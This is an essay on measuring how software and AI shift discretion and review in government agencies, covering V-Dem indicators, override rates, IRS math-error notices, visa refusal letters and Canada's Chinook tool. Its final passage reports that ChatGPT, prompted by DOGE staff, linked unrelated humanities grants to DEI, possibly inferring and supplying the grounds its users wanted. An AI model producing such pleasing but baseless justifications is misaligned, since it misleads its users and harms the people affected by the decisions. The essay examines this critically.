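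Laebens uses individual V-Dem indicators because composite indices track the state of democracy as a whole. Five cover horizontal accountability, including purges of judges and compliance with the high court, and seven cover vertical accountability, including harassment of journalists and intimidation at elections. A country becomes a potential case if at least one indicator of each kind has fallen significantly within five years. With twelve indicators and a 68% credibility threshold, this screen is fairly loose, and some of the declines it picks up will be noise. Laebens then uses other sources to remove cases that don't fit, such as countries still in transition to democracy.

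She identified 26 cases of executive aggrandizement between 1989 and 2019. In most, the incumbent was eventually forced from office, through democratic procedures or otherwise, and only a minority ended with the incumbent taking over and democracy breaking down. Power that shifts to an executive therefore often shifts back, so a measure should run long enough to capture the reversal. Using V-Dem's latest data, Nord and colleagues list ten countries where democracy is now improving after a period of decline, including Brazil and Poland, although Poland remains below its 2015 level.

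Laebens's definition requires both kinds of accountability to decline, which makes sense for finding would-be autocrats but would exclude most of the shifts that automation might cause. If software let an agency escape oversight by the courts while elections and the press stayed free, the change would not count, however long it lasted.

### Discretion written into statutes

Other measures start from the law. Legislatures often leave choices to agencies, and an index by the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran estimates how much room a US statute leaves. It depends on two ratios. The delegation ratio is the share of a law's provisions that hand authority to the executive. The constraint ratio reflects how many of the available limits Congress attached, such as deadlines, reporting duties and rights of appeal. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

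Discretion = delegation ratio × (1 − constraint ratio)

Suppose a disability law has 50 main provisions and 20 of them delegate authority, so its delegation ratio is 0.4. If Congress used 5 of 10 possible kinds of constraint, the constraint ratio is 0.5 and the discretion score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If Congress later added three more kinds of constraint, the score would fall to 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08. Because the two factors are multiplied, a law that delegates no authority scores zero regardless of its constraints.

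This index is more informative than a statute's page count, which some researchers have used as a rough sign of how tightly a legislature binds an agency. A long law might set detailed limits, or it might delegate a great deal through many separate provisions. But the index covers only a small part of all legislation, and it weights all provisions equally. Congress's one-line test of disability, for example, has probably given examiners more room for judgment than dozens of minor delegations combined.

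For automation, the larger problem is that the index measures the discretion that Congress grants to the executive as a whole. Suppose examiners used to make the choices under this disability law, and the agency then has software make them using a threshold that a small technical team controls. The law's score stays at 0.2, even though the examiners have lost nearly all their discretion and the technical team has gained a lot.

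### Expert judgment and countable events

Political scientists disagree about how far to trust expert ratings. Critics often worry that experts become more pessimistic as a group when the news is bad, which would make scores fall faster than institutions weaken. These critics tend to prefer measures based on events anyone can count, such as whether incumbents lose elections.

V-Dem's safeguards handle differences between experts better than shared changes in how experts rate. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be systematic as well as random, and that the model uses patterns of disagreement to estimate them. If every expert on a country became stricter in the same year, the model would detect no unusual disagreement and would probably record the lower ratings as a real decline. The invented cases might reveal some of this drift, but experts can skip them, and those who take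 part typically rate them for only about 20% of their questions.

V-Dem's US scores are hard to interpret because it relies mostly on academics, and the Trump administration spent 2025 in open conflict with universities. Some of the experts may have judged the administration more harshly for that reason. They may also have had better information than most people about what it was doing. Readers can't tell from the published scores which effect was larger.

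Counts rely less on expert judgment. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them on minor issues. They also cite a list of more than 600 lawsuits against the administration. Two people who count these should get the same totals, but the totals are hard to interpret. An order that renames a building counts the same as one that closes an agency. The number of lawsuits could be high because the government breaks the law more often, because people still expect courts to stop it, or both. Deciding which laws are minor also requires expert judgment.

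Researchers who combine scores from several countries must also choose how to weight them, whether the scores come from expert ratings or from counts. Nord and colleagues report that democracy in the world is back at its 1995 level if every country has equal weight, and at its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population. The V-Dem Steering Committee, using the same dataset, stresses that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Anyone who measures automated government will face a similar choice, since one large benefits agency may decide more cases than a hundred small regulators.

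The US decline in 2025 looks too large and too widely reported for the experts' shared pessimism to explain all of it. Their answers are useful for questions such as whether a government respects its constitution, but much less useful for questions about routine administration. Few experts on a country's judiciary could know how often claims examiners depart from a software recommendation, whereas an agency's records could show this directly.

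### A change inside one agency

The correction rate is the share of unlawful decisions that outside review puts right. For example, an agency might add an unlawful rule to its benefits software, which then wrongly refuses 20,000 people. If 400 of them sue and all win, and the agency pays those 400 promptly but leaves the rule in place, the correction rate is 2%.

The agency has kept its preferred outcome in 98% of the cases where the law was against it, but these measures could miss this. An expert who rates compliance with the courts could reasonably give this government full marks, because it obeyed every judgment. The hegemony indices stay the same, because the president controls no more seats or judges than before. Elections and the press are as free as before, which rules out aggrandizement under Laebens's definition. The statute has not changed, so its discretion score has not either.

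The closest V-Dem indicator concerns whether public administration is rigorous and impartial. It belongs to the index of equality before the law, not to either constraint index, and each country gets one rating for all its agencies. A problem in one benefits program would have to become a national scandal before it changed that rating much. The rating might then fall in the year journalists uncovered the problem, even if the agency had introduced the rule behind it five years earlier. V-Dem lets experts enter the exact date of a change, but this helps only if they know the date.

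National scores are still useful for recording political causes other than AI, such as the cancelled spending and unchecked appointments that Nord and colleagues describe. To find out when the benefits agency changed, however, a researcher would need the version history of its software and the outcomes of individual claims before and after each update.

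## Counting decisions that leave reviewable human judgement

A researcher with access to an agency's records could count the decisions that software made without any official's judgment and that the affected person cannot readily take to an independent body for review. In these cases, the software's output stands unless the agency chooses to change it.

### From officials to system designers

The best-known account of officials losing discretion to software, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), predates modern AI. It follows two areas of Dutch administration through decades of computerization and describes three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens directly and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through electronic forms and decision trees that settle much of the outcome. In a system-level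 bureaucracy, computers handle routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design or manage the systems or deal with questions and complaints.

Student grants went through all of these stages. Officials once had so much leeway that they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s, mostly to store records and print decisions. But to automate each step, the agency had to standardize the steps before it, because software can print decisions from templates only if cases fit into categories. By the early 1980s officials were still legally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986 the computer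 decided alone, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts, who had to decide what vague terms meant and which databases to link. For example, the designers of the student finance system wrote one reading of the travel-expense rules into its algorithm, and the administrative court rejected that reading. So a court could still overrule the designers, at least when somebody brought the issue before it.

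Bovens and Zouridis also see benefits in this change. Software that has no contact with a student can't penalize the student for owning a car. Research they cite found that decisions became legally much sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors came from cases where the software covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily. They therefore suggest that the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three, which is a good reason not to assume that adding a human to an automated process improves it.

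Two Dutch cases can't show how common this change is. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases, and expect automation to go furthest where the law has an if/then structure. The US disability test lacks that structure, which helps explain why human examiners still apply it. Language models weaken this limit because they can answer open questions, such as whether someone can work, even if they answer poorly.

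### Automation and review are separate

A fully automated decision can be easy to challenge. Dutch students who disagreed with the computer's decision could object and have a person look at their application. Dutch law requires such objection procedures, and people can then go to an administrative court without hiring a lawyer. By contrast, most US decisions not to enforce a law are almost impossible to challenge, even though people make them.

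| | Independent review is readily available | Independent review is not readily available |
|---|---|---|
| **An official judges the case** | US disability claims, which can go to a hearing and then to federal court | Most US decisions not to enforce a law |
| **Software settles the case** | Dutch student grants after 1986 | An automated tax correction whose notice leaves out the deadline for objecting |

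Some systems are hard to place in this table. According to GISWatch, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into categories between 2014 and 2019. A frontline official interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. The answers came from closed lists, with 22 permitted answers to the question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work (Niklas, *Profiling the unemployed*). The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, where they had less chance of getting help.

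An official took part in each of these cases, but the result was still not easy to challenge. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool deprived unemployed people of the right to appeal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that many of them complained under administrative law anyway, so they may have had some way to seek review, though not a dependable one.

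Automation can also change who has to start a court case. Until 1990 the Dutch state dealt with speeding under criminal law, and if a driver refused to pay the ticket, the prosecutor had to bring the case before a judge to get a penalty imposed. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the license plate, a computer sends a fixed fine, and the driver must appeal to stop it. Bovens and Zouridis report that such appeals are rare. Parliament made this change openly, but it still reduced the courts' routine role. The change also limited what an appeal could achieve. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but by 2002 the law no longer allowed this. A decision should therefore count as reviewable only if the reviewer has the power to change the outcome on the point in dispute.

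A decision's legal form also affects whether a court can review it. *Digitalisering* (2021), published by the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), notes that people can bring only formal decisions before the administrative courts. If software flags a family for investigation, the flag may not be a formal decision, even though it determines who has to spend months producing documents. The Council recommends stronger arrangements for correction, objection and appeal when agencies use complex algorithms.

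### A formula for the volume at issue

The number of decisions that lack both an official's judgment and practical access to review is:

V = N × s × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of decisions an agency makes in a year, s is the share that a system settles, and r is the share of system-settled decisions that people can in practice take to independent review.

Suppose an agency makes 200,000 decisions a year, a system settles 10% of them, and half of the people affected have practical access to review. V is then 200,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 10,000. Some years later, the agency makes 800,000 decisions a year, the system settles 75% of them, and access to review is unchanged. V is now 800,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 300,000.

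V grew thirtyfold, from 10,000 to 300,000, because N grew by a factor of 4 and s by a factor of 7.5. Growth in N alone would have raised V to 40,000, and growth in s alone would have raised it to 75,000. Most of the increase (195,000 out of 290,000) occurred only because both grew.

A rise in s takes decisions away from officials, whereas N may grow only because the population is aging or the legislature has created a new benefit. Dividing V by N removes the effect of the caseload and leaves s × (1 − r), which rises from 5% to 37.5% in this example. The separation is imperfect because automation can also raise N. Agencies are encouraged to make more decisions when each one costs less, as happened when Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the pursuit of welfare debts. Researchers should therefore publish N, s and r alongside V.

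A rise in V doesn't prove that courts have lost power. In the first year of the example, officials decided 180,000 cases. If half of those also lacked practical access to review, courts could not in practice review 100,000 of the agency's 200,000 decisions that year, or 400,000 of its 800,000 in the later year, which is 50% in both. Officials used to decide most of the unreviewable cases and could notice when a rule gave an absurd result. Software now decides three-quarters of them, so the executive has lost an internal check. A fall in r would be more direct evidence of a shift in power between branches.

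Under the formula, review would have to improve enough to raise r from 50% to about 98% to make up for automation and keep V at 10,000 in the later year.

Researchers could easily miscalculate V by using an average value of r for the whole agency. Suppose that in the later year, 80% of people whose cases an official decided have access to review. For the agency's average to be 50%, only 40% of people whose cases the system settled can have access, and V is 360,000 instead of 300,000. The error would be larger if the agency mainly automated the programs whose claimants are least able to appeal.

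Of the three inputs, r is the hardest to measure. The appeal rate is a poor substitute because people who are satisfied with a decision don't appeal. A better method would be to draw a random sample of system-settled decisions and check a few things about each one:

- The notice gave a specific reason and the deadline for a challenge.
- The person could reach an independent court or tribunal without first paying a disputed sum that they could not afford.
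- That body could change the outcome, and could do so before the harm became permanent.

Researchers could reasonably disagree about some of these conditions, such as how much delay is too much, so they should report r under both a strict and a lenient standard. They should also calculate V separately for each kind of decision, so that a $20 tax correction doesn't count the same as the loss of a disability pension.

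### Detecting human review in name only

The share s includes decisions that officials sign but almost never change. An agency will usually describe these as human decisions, as the Dutch ministry could have done in the early 1980s, so researchers need a way to tell whether the official is really deciding.

The obvious place to start is how often officials override the system. A very low rate is consistent with rubber-stamping, but it is also what an excellent system would produce. Suppose that one system is wrong in 0.5% of cases and officials correct every mistake. Another is wrong in 5% of cases and officials correct one mistake in ten. If officials never change a correct output, both have an override rate of 0.5%. In general:

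Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

In this formula, e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that officials correct, and f is the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake. Human control depends on c, which is 100% for the first system and 10% for the second. An agency could estimate c by having other officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output, and having lawyers identify which outputs were unlawful. It could then check what share of the unlawful outputs the original officials had changed.

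Tests that rely on identifying errors work less well where the law allows more than one outcome, because a different answer isn't necessarily an error. But discretion makes another test possible. Suppose two officials working independently disagree about 15% of disability claims, while officials who see a software recommendation depart from it in only 0.5% of similar claims. The officials who see the recommendation are probably deferring to it. The software's accuracy could not easily explain such a low rate, because officials would disagree more often than that even with software that perfectly predicted the typical official's decision.

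Officials at the Polish job centers accepted profiling results that they did not trust. According to AlgorithmWatch, an official evaluation found that 44% of local centers considered the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Yet *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to show that frontline officials were reluctant to override the results. It traces this reluctance partly to government policy and to how the offices were organized. The officials' failure to override results was therefore weak evidence that the system was accurate.

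The same study found that some officials worked around the system without openly correcting it. An official might, for instance, steer the interview toward answers that would produce a better category. The records would then show agreement even though a human had changed the outcome, so the override rate can understate human influence as well as overstate it. Interviews with officials and unusual clusters of scores just above a cutoff can reveal such practices.

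Time per case is a useful second sign. An official who completes 40 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 12 minutes on each. That may be enough to check a student's enrollment, but nobody can read a 1,000-page medical file in that time. An agency could also compare the time officials spend on correct and incorrect AI outputs. If they approve both equally quickly, they are probably not looking for mistakes. Computer logs are imperfect evidence of reading time, since a file may stay open while nobody is reading it.

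Rules about giving reasons can also discourage officials from disagreeing. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but changing it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, officials with daily targets lose time and draw attention to themselves whenever they disagree. Such a rule has a sensible purpose, because unexplained overrides can hide favoritism. But if the agency requires reasons only for disagreement, its records will not show why anyone agreed. It could instead require a short reason in a random sample of both kinds of case and see whether the override rate rises. An auditor can find unequal requirements in the agency's forms and manuals, without access to personnel files.

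Agencies may also drop human review because they lack the resources for it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports remarks by Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department. Rojas said "we just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a human in the loop, and that AI tools would have to do the work and report back. He was talking about IT tools and AI agents, not decisions on benefits, and he wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favored keeping humans in the loop at the same event. The remarks suggest that staff cuts could raise s even if the software has not improved, though they don't show that any agency has stopped reviewing decisions about individuals. Researchers should therefore track the number of reviewers along with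 the override rate.

### What AI inventories count

The US government's inventory of its AI uses cannot supply N, s or r. The White House's Office of Management and Budget decides what agencies must report, and the form in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers each use's purpose, outputs, vendor, training data and starting date. It does not cover how many decisions the system affects or how often officials override it. For high-impact uses in full deployment, agencies must also state whether people can appeal or contest the outcome, but an agency could truthfully answer yes even if the appeal went only to the office that made the decision.

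Many agencies have not completed even this part of the form. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't use the inventory to estimate r, although an empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing.

Counting uses also misleads about where automated decisions are made. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA listed 425 uses. The Brookings figures imply that the Social Security Administration listed about 33, of which 17 support services and benefits. By this count, NASA appears to use AI about 13 times as much, although the Social Security Administration decides millions of claims and NASA decides very few cases about individuals. Passchier's figure of 74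 uses in the Dutch public sector has the same weakness.

The growth figures are no more reliable. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Brookings gives the same 2025 total but an increase of 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024. NASA's own total rose from 18 to 425 largely because it began to include research projects, and a spokeswoman said that its actual use had not changed much. NASA's rise accounts for more than a quarter of the overall increase if the Brookings figure is right.

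The label "high-impact" is closer to what measuring s requires, but its definition leaves out some of the most important cases. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag systems that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

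Some of these judgments are probably correct. But an agency can always say that the principal basis for a decision is the official who signs it, even if that official almost never departs from the system's output. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system is the principal basis. She thinks it is much easier to say whether a system is part of the decision-making process. If an agency published override rates, outsiders would have some way to check its claim.

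The inventory also excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. OMB lets agencies report common commercial uses as a group, including tools that write first drafts or summarize long reports, unless a use is high-impact. But a summary of a medical file can determine the outcome of a claim if the examiner reads nothing else. Because the inventory covers only AI, it probably also misses many ordinary fixed-rule programs, which make a great many official decisions.

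The inventory is more useful for finding systems to investigate. For example, it lists two tools that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, uses to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders on diversity programs. This is an early, narrow instance of the central control that Rozenshtein predicts. A researcher could ask the agency how many grants the tools flagged, how many of the flagged grants were cleared by officials, and whether applicants who lost funding could challenge the result. To answer such questions, an agency needs to log the software version, the output, the final decision, the time spent, the notice sent and the result of any challenge for each case.

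### Tax corrections under "math error" authority

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was rapidly correcting millions of tax returns before the current generation of AI. Normally, if the IRS thinks that someone owes more tax, it must send a formal notice and allow 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, the only court that will hear the dispute before the taxpayer pays. Congress has made an exception for "mathematical or clerical errors", for which the IRS can change the tax bill first and send a notice afterward. *Continue to Limit the IRS's Use of "Math Error Authority"* (2024), by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the official who represents taxpayers inside the agency, reports that there are now 22 categories of these errors.

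Taxpayers who object to such a correction within 60 days get it reversed without having to send evidence, and the IRS must then use the normal procedure if it still wants the money. After 60 days, they generally lose access to the Tax Court. They can usually still pay the bill and sue for a refund in another federal court, but that is of little use to those who can't afford to pay. They can also send the IRS evidence and ask it to reconsider, and a few get back to the Tax Court if the IRS later tries to seize their property. The value of r therefore depends heavily on whether taxpayers understand the IRS's letter in time to object.

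Many people probably did not in 2021. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Math Error Part I* reports that the IRS made 628,997 of these corrections in 2020 up to July 15, and about 9 million in the same period of 2021. About 7.4 million of the 2021 corrections concerned the Recovery Rebate Credit, a pandemic payment. About 6.5 million notices left out the 60-day deadline (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2024). People also had trouble reaching the IRS to ask about a notice, since its main phone lines had a service level of only 16% in the first half of 2021. Even complete notices could be vague. One version listed four possible reasons for changing the credit and left taxpayers to work out which applied (National Taxpayer Advocate, *Math Error Notices*, 2022).

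The apparent large rise in V came from a new credit that Congress had created, which raised N, and not from a sudden increase in automation. IRS staff were manually reviewing every return that claimed the credit, so software alone did not settle all of these cases. Nobody has published how often those staff departed from what the computer proposed. The estimates here assume that r was zero, meaning no recipient had practical access to review. V would then be 650,000 if the system settled only 10% of the 6.5 million cases, and 6.5 million if it settled all of them. This tenfold range comes entirely from not knowing s. Zero is too low for r, because some taxpayers will have known about the deadline or asked a professional.

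The problem was also temporary. At the National Taxpayer Advocate's request, the IRS sent new letters that explained the right to object, and restarted the 60-day period. The correction reached millions of people and required no software changes because the fault was in the notice. Late in 2025, Congress passed a law requiring clearer notices, with what the Advocate calls unanimous bipartisan support. Legislators could still fix a problem in mass administration once someone with access to the agency's records had described it to them.

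The corrections were often doubtful. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *MSP #12* cites a 2011 study of cases in which the IRS had rejected the identification number of a child or other dependent. The agency later reversed 55% of these corrections. It reverses them automatically on request, so this figure alone doesn't show that the original corrections were wrong. But the study also found that the IRS could have identified 56% of the reversals from its own data, which is about 31% of all these corrections. More than 40,000 people who never got a reversal may have lost refunds they were entitled to, averaging $1,274 each, and they would not appear in any count of appeals.

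The advocate recommended that the IRS measure how often it reverses each type of math error. The agency did not adopt the recommendation. It replied that it could see when a return had a math error and a later reduction in tax, but could not be certain the two were connected, because no single code in its records linked them. So the IRS could not routinely calculate a reversal rate for a program that changed millions of tax bills, although a one-off study had done so for one category.

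The Treasury Department has asked Congress several times for authority to add new categories of math error by regulation, so that the IRS could correct returns that don't match government or outside databases. These corrections would cost less than the normal procedure, and some would be plainly right. The advocate opposes the request because Treasury and the IRS would decide for themselves which databases were reliable enough. If Congress granted it, the executive could reduce taxpayers' access to the Tax Court, and so the court's caseload, by issuing a regulation, even if the software stayed the same.

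## Measuring whether official reasons become thinner

A decision letter that gives a reason and a deadline for appeal may still be of little use in court if the reason had nothing to do with the decision. Judges depend on reasons because they rarely examine a case from the beginning. Caputo argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) that courts often can't tell whether an expert agency made the right decision, but they can check whether it gave reasons and considered the whole record. The agency must also give its true reasons rather than plausible ones it came up with afterward.

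Froomkin (2023), in *The Death of Administrative Law*, argues that power moves from Congress to the president when agencies have weaker duties to explain their decisions. Congress can't control directly how agencies carry out the law, so it gives them discretion and requires them to explain how they used it. Independent judges enforce that requirement. Suppose a statute tells an agency to limit a chemical by weighing health against cost. If the agency has to explain the limit, a court can see whether it weighed those two things or just did what the White House wanted. Without an explanation, Congress's choice of factors has little effect. Froomkin thinks the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts is retreating from this kind of review and instead imposing its own restrictions on agencies in advance.

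This argument concerns legal doctrine, not software, and the overall effect on the president is uncertain. Restrictions set in advance also limit the executive, and in 2019 the same Court still demanded "genuine justifications for important decisions", which Judge Colleen McMahon quotes in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). But reasons could also lose their value without any change in doctrine. If software could produce convincing explanations with almost no effort, courts could keep demanding them but learn less from each one.

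### Naming the algorithm and the borrowed data

In advice on digital government, the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2018) recommended a stricter duty to give reasons when agencies use software. Agencies should explain in each decision which decision rules (algorithms) they used and which data they took from other public bodies. The Council also wanted a person to reconsider automated decisions when somebody objects. It was especially worried about data from other bodies, because people may be unable to check whether the data are correct and may have to prove their own innocence.

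The Council gave an example from 2013, when average-speed cameras mistook campers and cars with bicycle racks for cars towing trailers, which have a lower speed limit. The system had compared each vehicle's length with the normal length for its type. After the error was discovered, the justice minister saw no way to correct the wrongful fines on the government's own initiative, so drivers had to appeal. A driver who knows only the recorded speed and the limit may not realize that anything went wrong, but the mistake would be obvious if the notice also mentioned the length rule.

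The government published the non-binding advice without responding to the individual recommendations, but promised to consider them in its digital agenda. The 2017 Dutch ruling on the nitrogen program had already gone further than this advice for one kind of decision. An applicant who knows only an algorithm's name can ask for more information, while an expert with the underlying data and assumptions can check the calculation.

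An applicant would learn much less from a letter that names a learned model than from one that names a fixed rule. In 2021 the Raad van State warned that the combined complexity of laws, their translation into software, and the software itself could leave citizens, parliament and judges unable to form a proper view of how the government carries out the law.

### Five measures

Researchers could compare an agency's letters from before and after it adopts new software on five measures:

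- *Existence* is the share of unfavorable decisions for which the agency recorded a reason at the time and sent it to the person affected.
- *Specificity* is how closely the reasons fit the case. To test it, researchers could remove the names from a letter, give a reader five files from the same office, and ask which file the letter belongs to. With pure boilerplate, readers would be right about 20% of the time.
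- *Duplication* is the share of a letter's text that also appears in other letters, leaving out passages that the law requires in all of them.
- *Reproducibility* is whether an outsider who applies the stated reason to this file, and to similar ones, gets the same results as the agency.
- *Causation* is whether the outcome would have changed if the stated reason had not applied.

Causation is the most important of these and the hardest to measure. If software decided the case, an auditor can copy the file, change only the fact the letter gives as the reason, and run the software again. Suppose an agency refused 200 visa applications for lack of money, and the auditor raises every applicant's bank balance above the required amount. If 180 of the copies are then approved, lack of money was decisive in 90% of the cases. If only 10 are approved, it was decisive in 5%, and the other 190 applicants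 received a reason that made no difference to the outcome.

The auditor needs the exact version of the software that the agency used at the time. Rerunning the unchanged files first also helps, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If a letter gives two grounds that are each sufficient for refusal, removing one would not change the outcome even if both were genuine, so the auditor should remove both together.

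Nobody can rerun a human official's decision in this way. An agency could instead give other officials pairs of files that differ only in the relevant fact. This would show how officials generally treat that fact, but not why a particular official refused a particular person.

### Two invented refusal letters

Suppose an immigration office refuses visas to two students. One receives a 27-word letter: "You must show $20,000 for tuition and living costs in your first year. Your bank statement of March 3 shows $14,200. We are therefore refusing your application."

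A learned model gives the other student's application a risk score of 0.71, and the office refuses everyone above 0.70. A language model then receives the file and the outcome, but not the score, and writes a 400-word letter. The letter mentions the student's hometown, previous degree, chosen course, savings, and a brother who lives abroad. It concludes that the study plan lacks a convincing purpose.

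| Measure | 27-word letter about money | 400-word letter about the study plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The student receives a reason | The student receives a reason |
| Specificity | Two facts from the file, the date and the balance | Five personal facts, so any reader could match the letter to the file |
| Duplication | 24 of the 27 words (89%) are the same in every letter of this kind | Almost no text in common with other letters |
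| Reproducibility | Anyone can compare $14,200 with $20,000 | Two careful readers could disagree about what counts as a convincing purpose |
| Causation | The office would have approved the application if the account had held $20,000 | A better study plan would make no difference unless it happened to lower the score |

The short letter is much better, although it has more duplicated text and fewer personal details. The student who receives it can find another $5,800 or show that the office misread the statement. The other student might pay a lawyer to help rewrite a study plan that played no part in the refusal. If that student sued, a judge could find the letter reasonable without learning about the 0.70 threshold that decided the application.

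Duplication alone is a poor measure of whether reasons have become thinner, because template text does little harm if the same rule applies to everyone and the agency fills in the fact that mattered in each case. Duplication is more worrying when readers also can't match each letter to its case file.

### Why longer explanations prove little

Length used to be a rough sign of effort, because an official who wrote two pages about a file had usually read it. A language model can use the same file to write two fluent pages in favor of a refusal and two more in favor of an approval. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Caputo, whose more optimistic view Broughel was answering, agreed that agencies need incentives to use AI in the right ways.

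An agency could check how much its drafting tool's letters reveal about the merits of its decisions by having the tool argue both sides of 100 cases. Experienced officials who don't know the real outcomes would then choose the better-supported letter in each pair. If they choose the letter that matches the real outcome only about 50 times, the quality of the writing is no evidence that the decision was right. Good letters can be written for either side of some close cases, so most of the sample should be cases that officials consider clear.

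Specificity and duplication have the same weakness as length, because a model can easily add personal details and vary its wording. Once an agency uses such a tool, reproducibility and causation are much more informative than the other measures.

Drafting tools could also improve the reasons officials give. An overworked official may write one vague sentence where a tool could turn the same notes into an explanation the applicant understands. If the official records the decisive ground before opening the tool, the tool only has to explain a decision the official has already justified, and an auditor can later compare the letter with the official's note.

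### Visa refusals in Canada

Canadian visa officers use a tool called Chinook to speed up bulk processing of applications. Meurrens's *Chinook*, which draws on a government affidavit, describes how the tool extracts details from applications and puts many applicants on one spreadsheet, where officers can complete administrative steps in batches. One module offers officers pre-generated reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that the public learned about Chinook through court proceedings. Chinook is closer to a spreadsheet than to a learned model, so it is mainly useful as evidence of how bulk processing can affect official reasons without modern AI.

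The tool can also affect which reasons are kept. *Chinook*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports that the notes officers make while reviewing applications are not saved in the main case system and are lost when the officer closes the spreadsheet. Those notes might have been the best evidence of why an officer refused an applicant.

*Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper from another law firm, uses court statistics and judgments to argue that officers often rely on boilerplate. Lawyers mostly see refusals that applicants want to fight, so their cases can't show how common boilerplate is among all refusals. A rise in refusals could also come from new policies or a change in who applies.

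In February 2022 the Federal Court dismissed Ocran, a test case on whether the government's records were complete in cases processed with the Chinook tool. *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), from the immigration department (IRCC), explains that the court did not rule on the records because the parties did not directly dispute them. The court considered only whether the officer's decision was reasonable. The department concluded that it could defend decisions made with Chinook in the same way as any others.

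*Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Battista, 2024) concerned a study permit and a related visa. The applicants argued that the government should have provided background on how the officer used Chinook, and that the tool had fettered the officer's discretion. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Justice Battista thought the court was not the place to get more information about the tool in a case like this one. But the judge set aside the refusal because the officer's reasons were inadequate, as the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains.

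In both cases the judges focused on the reasons and largely did not examine the tool. This approach protects applicants when the reasons are visibly poor, but it would do much less for someone who received a fluent letter unrelated to the real decision. Courts may therefore find it easier to deal with obvious boilerplate than with well-written text from a language model.

Neither the law firm's paper nor the two cases can show that Chinook made reasons thinner, since officers may have used stock phrases before they had it. A researcher could collect refusal letters from the same visa offices in the year before and the year after each began using the tool. Readers who didn't know the dates would then try to match each letter to its file. If the offices started at different times, the comparison would also help separate Chinook's effect from that of a national policy change.

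### Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

There is much better evidence about a set of American decisions. In early April 2025, DOGE staff cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. An official who had worked there for roughly two decades could remember only "a couple" of earlier terminations. McMahon uses emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how DOGE chose which grants to cancel.

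NEH staff had already rated the grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as not applicable. He submitted short descriptions of these grants to ChatGPT with the question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no and gave an explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

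ChatGPT linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. These explanations mention each grant's subject, so many would score well on specificity and duplication even though they are poor reasons. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that DOGE wanted grounds for cancellation and supplied them. That is plausible, but the words "at all" in the prompt would also have led a careful human to answer yes quite often. Running the same descriptions through a neutrally worded prompt would help separate these two possible causes.

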